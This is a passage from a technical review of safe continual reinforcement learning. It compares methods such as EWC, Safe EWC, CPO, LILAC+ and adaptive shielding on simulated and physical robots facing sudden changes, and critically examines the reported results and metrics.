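Kosoy gets a finite bound where Cohen and Hutter have only a limit, but for a much narrower range of worlds. The agent can see the complete state at every step, and the rules for moving between states never change. The state could therefore include visible wear but not a hidden crack. If the machine began to follow a hypothesis that the agent had already removed, the agent could not restore that hypothesis. An action that all the remaining hypotheses treat as safe is, in effect, certified permanently.

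All these designs need a capable mentor, as do the help-seeking agents of Plaut, Zhu and Russell. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) notes that mentors can be costly or impractical at scale, and proposes an agent that instead declines to act when an input looks too unfamiliar. It learns only where it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic. This agent doesn't need a mentor, but declining unfamiliar inputs doesn't help when a cracked rail leaves every input looking familiar.

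## What happens when deep reinforcement learning agents meet changing conditions?

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to choose actions, which lets an agent control a car or a walking robot from dozens of sensor readings. One network, the policy, turns each observation into an action. Some agents also train a second network to estimate how much harm the policy will do. These agents usually have no formal certificate, because nobody has proved a limit on the chance that the networks are wrong. They rely instead on the policy and the harm estimate, which can go out of date just as a certificate can. For example, a policy trained on a four-legged robot keeps producing four-legged movements after two legs have broken off.

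### A cheetah, an ant and a coffee mug

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey and colleagues tested eight learning methods on three simulated tasks with sudden, drastic changes.

| Task | What changes | Phases | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner | it loses its back or front leg, then gets it back | 8 of 1 million steps | 1 for each step above 3.21 m/s |
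| Ant, a four-legged crawler | it loses both back or both front legs, then gets them back | 8 of 1 million steps | 1 for each step above 2.62 m/s |
| Robot arm with a coffee mug in its way | it has to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again | 6 of 2 million steps | the mug's tilt in degrees, or 90 if it lies on its side |

The cheetah and the ant go through the same sequence: intact, back legs missing, intact, front legs missing, back legs missing, intact, front legs missing, intact. They earn reward for speed, so obeying the speed limit lowers their reward. A robot that falls over and lies still counts as safe.

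The agents receive a signal from the simulator when each phase begins, so these experiments don't test whether an agent can detect a change. Safety is also a soft constraint. The methods with a cost limit aim for a cost of at most 25, which allows a cheetah to exceed the speed limit for 25 steps per episode.

The baseline is PPO, a standard algorithm that avoids large changes to the policy in any one update and does not account for safety. Three methods add a limit on safety cost. CPO restricts each update to policies that are predicted to stay within the limit. PPO-Lag penalizes safety cost and increases the penalty while the cost is above the limit, and CPPO-PID adjusts the penalty more quickly. Two other methods are designed to prevent forgetting. Experience replay mixes old data into each update, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limits changes to the parts of the network that were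 important in earlier phases.

At the end of each phase, EWC saves the network's weights and estimates how strongly each one influenced the agent's choice of actions. In later phases, it adds a penalty to the quantity that the network is trained to minimise:

Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its saved value, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 10, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 2.5 to the penalty if its importance is 2, but only 0.0125 if its importance is 0.01. The agent therefore learns new tasks mainly by changing weights that mattered little for the old ones.

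Coursey and colleagues propose two versions that take safety into account. Safe EWC subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. If we ignore the small effort penalty, a cheetah at the speed limit receives a reward of 3.2 per step, and speeding gives it more than that only above 8.2 m/s. Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) leaves the reward unchanged but divides each sample's contribution to Fᵢ by one plus its cost. Steps above the speed limit then count half as much, which makes it easier for the agent to change the weights that produced them.

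The results are averages over five runs. Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a condition and the start of the next visit to the same condition, as a share of the range of rewards. The costs seem to be sums of averages over many episodes, so they can be used to compare methods but not to count unsafe steps.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cost | Forgetting | Ant: reward | Cost | Forgetting |
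|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 0.24 | 3,282 | 9,181 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 0.59 | 2,709 | 886 | 0.30 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 831 | 0.28 | 2,676 | 1,010 | 0.00 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 0.24 | 2,689 | 801 | 0.01 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 667 | 0.17 | – | – | – |
| EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 0.24 | 3,645 | 11,062 | 0.01 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 0.18 | 2,690 | 312 | 0.05 |
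| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 6,294 | 0.22 | 3,740 | 11,209 | 0.01 |

Safe EWC had the lowest cost in both tasks. Its cost was 95 per cent lower than PPO's for the cheetah and 97 per cent lower for the ant, while its reward was about a fifth lower. It clearly had a lower cost than the methods with a cost limit for the ant, but for the cheetah its cost varied so much between runs that it may not be better than CPO. CF-EWC was about as unsafe as ordinary EWC, probably because nothing in its objective discourages speeding. Experience replay had a low cost for the cheetah, mainly because the cheetah never learned to run fast, and experience replay ran out of memory on the other tasks. Forgetting was low for the ant because most agents were still improving when the phases ended.

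The mug task was much harder.

| Method | Tasks completed | Cost | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 112,210 | 0.44 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 | 0.56 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 55,758 | 0.03 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | 18,057 | −0.62 |
| EWC | 88% | 130,253 | 0.37 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 | 0.07 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 126,259 | 0.51 |

The agents with the lowest costs hardly ever completed a task. Safe EWC never closed the drawer. Its penalty for a fallen mug is 5 × 90 = 450 per step, so keeping the arm away from the mug may bring more reward than doing the task. The cost limit may also have been stricter than intended. Coursey and colleagues chose 25 because they considered a tilt of 25 degrees acceptable, but if the limit applies to a whole episode of 500 steps, it allows an average tilt of only 0.05 degrees. The costs also varied too widely for five runs to rank the methods reliably. The standard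 deviation of PPO's cost was more than twice its average.

### Why memory and safety pull against each other

The speed limit and the rule about the mug never changed, yet agents trained with every method in the published cost comparison broke them more often at the start of a phase. CPO's safety cost jumped when the arm's task changed from closing the tap to pushing the button. It jumped again when that change was repeated, even though the agent had already practised the button task for two million steps. Safe EWC showed no such jump, but it completed far fewer tasks. The forgetting scores don't measure this problem because they use only reward or task success, so an agent that kept all its skill at pushing buttons but forgot to avoid the mug could still get a perfect score.

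EWC can preserve unsafe behaviour along with useful skills, because it protects weights that influenced the agent's actions, whether or not those actions were safe. If the intact cheetah learned to run too fast, EWC helps preserve that behaviour, and slowing down later may require changing the weights that EWC protects. The penalty also grows, because each finished phase adds a term, so there are seven by the eighth phase. A method with a cost limit, by contrast, changes the policy until the current cost is acceptable, and may overwrite weights that the agent needs when an earlier condition returns.

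Repairing the cheetah seems to be more dangerous than damaging it. PPO's cost per phase was 20,007 with an intact cheetah, 1,196 without the back leg and 903 without the front leg, because an injured cheetah can seldom run fast enough to break the speed limit. The result could well be the opposite in a task where the danger was falling over.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the safety cost directly to the quantity that training minimises, instead of subtracting it from the reward. Safety was much worse than with Safe EWC. They suggest that the cost term was too weak compared with the others, but it probably had no effect at all, because the reported reward, forgetting and cost are identical to those of ordinary EWC to the last digit. A recorded cost is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the network's current weights, so adding it doesn't affect how training adjusts them.

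### Forecasting a change that is too large

An agent could also become more cautious before conditions change. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, proposes a general framework for this, called LILAC+. It checks each action against three kinds of limit:

- Context-based limits depend on current and forecast conditions. For example, a car must keep a longer distance in dense traffic.
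- Adaptation-speed limits become stricter when conditions are likely to change faster than the agent can adapt.
- Budget limits divide the remaining safety budget among the remaining steps. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps to go, each step may cost at most 0.1, or less if the forecast is risky.

If an action breaks one of these limits, the system replaces it with one that is allowed or with a fallback. In a simulation of a car joining a motorway, an agent without limits averaged 165.1 violations, one with fixed limits 4.76 and LILAC+ 1.55. The fixed limits prevented 97 per cent of the violations. LILAC+'s adaptive limits removed two-thirds of the rest and lowered the reward by another 8 per cent. However, LILAC+ read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so this experiment didn't test detection either.

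*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by the same author, develops the second kind of limit and makes the agent infer the conditions itself. It works as follows:

1. A network summarises the latest observations and actions as a list of numbers that describes current conditions, and a second network forecasts this list ten updates ahead.
2. The distance between the two lists, A, is the size of the expected change.
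3. The agent compares A with a capacity C, which comes from its training record. The calculation takes the sizes of past changes after which the violation rate stayed acceptable for 1,000 steps, and sets C near the upper end of them. The ratio is ρ = A/(C + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. If ρ is above 1, the highest predicted safety cost that the agent may accept falls from τ₀ to τ₀ − λ(ρ − 1), where λ sets how sharply the limit tightens.

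For example, suppose C is 2, τ₀ is 0.3 and λ is 0.2. A forecast change of 3 gives ρ = 1.5 and lowers the limit to 0.2, so an action with a predicted cost of 0.25 is no longer allowed. The agent still estimates that cost under current conditions, so it uses the forecast to adjust its caution without predicting which actions will become dangerous.

The test again used a car joining a motorway. At each step, traffic conditions had a 50 per cent chance of staying the same. Each of ten runs lasted 20,000 steps. One variant lowered the reward for risky actions when ρ was above 1, another blocked those actions, and the full method did both. The table gives violation rates with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

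| Variant | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000–5,000 after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 6.9% ± 0.7 | 8.4% ± 0.4 | 7.0% ± 0.5 |
| Lower reward only | 5.6% ± 2.2 | 4.2% ± 2.7 | 6.0% ± 0.5 |
| Blocking only | 5.1% ± 1.2 | 3.4% ± 1.7 | 3.1% ± 0.6 |
| Both | 4.4% ± 1.0 | 5.4% ± 1.0 | 4.0% ± 0.3 |

The full method had the lowest rate in the first column, but its advantage over blocking alone was small compared with the uncertainty. Blocking alone did better in the other two columns.

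These figures are a poor measure of the period just after a change. Conditions changed about every two steps, so each window of 1,000 steps contains around 500 further changes, and the first column is close to an average over the whole run. Even in the calmest setting tested, with a 99 per cent chance of no change at each step, a window contains about ten changes. The capacity C has the same problem, because it depends on what happened in the 1,000 steps after each change. Forecasting is also difficult in this test. If an update takes one step, the forecast has to span about five random changes and can hardly be better than a guess.

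The table also contradicts the definitions in two rows. For both partial variants, the worst 1,000 steps have a lower violation rate than the average of other 1,000-step periods in the same runs, which is impossible. The paper reports no task reward, so the safer cars may just have driven more timidly. It also includes no comparison with a fixed limit, which had prevented most of the violations in the earlier experiment. The results support the conclusion that blocking risky actions made this simulated car safer, but they don't show that the ratio ρ identifies changes from which the agent can't recover.

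A third paper by Tomashevskiy, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, has a better design for testing forecasts because conditions change only between episodes. Without a safety method, the collision rate of a standard learning algorithm rose from 5.6 per cent in constant conditions to 19.1 per cent when conditions changed after half the episodes. The paper also tested each part of the method separately, with changes after 30 per cent of episodes:

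| Safety method | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17.52% |
| Fixed limit | 6.72% |
| Limit based on current conditions | 2.74% |
| Limit based on a forecast | 2.03% |
| Forecast with a margin for forecasting errors | 0.21% |

The forecast itself added little, but allowing for its errors reduced collisions by about 90 per cent. The full method also earned more reward than the fixed limit and kept a smaller minimum distance from other cars, so the reduction didn't come just from more cautious driving. This is the best evidence for forecasting in the three papers, although it rests on three training runs per algorithm. The paper also reports success on other road layouts, but its averages for the motorway layout exactly match those of the main merging test, which suggests that some rows are mislabelled.

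### Changes that nobody announces

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) changed the physics of a simulated robot at the start of every episode without telling the agent. They multiplied gravity, friction, mass and two other properties by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7, and later tested more extreme values. The agent infers the new physics from its recent movements and predicts where each action would take it. It then blocks actions that might bring it too close to an obstacle, using a safety margin that widens after large prediction errors. In most tasks, the agent balanced safety and reward better than rival methods, even though those methods received the true physical values. But if no action passes the check, the agent takes the one with the best score, which may still be unsafe.

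Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, also tested unannounced changes, partly on a real vehicle. Their agent predicts its observations and rewards 15 steps ahead. It raises an alarm when the average error in either is more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, then retrains on new data only. When they weakened one leg of a simulated four-legged robot, it tripped and sometimes fell, but its gait usually stabilised after about four minutes, although in one run it never recovered.

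The researchers then moved a policy trained in simulation to a model car a tenth of full size. The car drove jerkily, got too close to the walls and crashed. After about eight minutes of retraining, it drove steadily. When the researchers later put socks on its rear wheels to reduce their grip, it sometimes spun out of control in corners and its reward fell by about 20 per cent. The error in its predicted rate of turning jumped, but the average error across all its predicted observations barely rose. Averaging hides such a jump because if 20 readings start with equal errors and one error grows fivefold, the average rises by only 20 per cent. The agent therefore also needs to monitor the reward or individual readings.

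This is evidence that a deep learning agent can recover from an unannounced change. But Domberg and Schildbach measure recovery by reward and time, and they describe falls and crashes without giving numbers. The agent has no safety limit while it relearns, and a full-sized car might not survive several crashes the way a model car can.

Other hardware experiments focus on safety during learning. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, give speed less weight in the reward as a walking robot's tilt approaches its limit. For a single constraint, speed loses a quarter of its weight when the estimated tilt is halfway to the limit, and all of it at the limit. A physical four-legged robot learned to walk within an hour without falling, including on slippery ground and with a shifting load. But it learned from scratch in these conditions, so the experiment doesn't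 show what happens when a robot trained on firm ground steps onto ice. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025) did include a sudden change. Halfway through training, the researchers buckled half of the robot's actuators or broke them with a bolt cutter. The robot learned to balance almost as well as it did without the damage, but this result concerns performance rather than harm.

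*SLowRL* (2026) adds a fallback. While a robot adapts to new surroundings, a filter hands control to a separate recovery policy if it predicts that the robot will tilt too far. The recovery policy was prepared in simulations with varied weights, friction and pushes, but like other fallbacks it may fail outside the range simulated. Safety estimates can also update too slowly. In the hardware tests of *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026), a robot updates its estimate of which states are safe two to five times a second but chooses an action 50 times a second. It therefore takes 10 to 25 actions on each estimate, and a sudden change can make all of them unsafe.

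These experiments count different things, so their figures can't be compared directly:

| Experiment | Does the agent know about the change? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* | yes | safety cost over whole phases |
| Tomashevskiy, LILAC+ | yes, from the simulator | violations over the whole test |
| *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* | no, it infers conditions | violations in 1,000-step windows with many changes |
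| *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* | no, it infers conditions | collision rate over all episodes |
| Kwon and colleagues | no | share of unsafe steps in whole episodes |
| Domberg and Schildbach | no | reward and recovery time |
| Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong | no sudden change | excessive tilt during learning |

None of them counts violations between one unannounced change and the next. The drone experiments with Event-Triggered SafeOpt come closer, with a count of crashes after a single change. The same behaviour can look harmless or disastrous depending on the period over which violations are measured. Suppose a robot exceeds its safety limit on each of the first 50 steps after a change and then never again. Its violation rate is 0.005 per cent over a phase of a million steps, 5 per cent over an episode of 1,000 steps and 100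 per cent over the first 50 steps.
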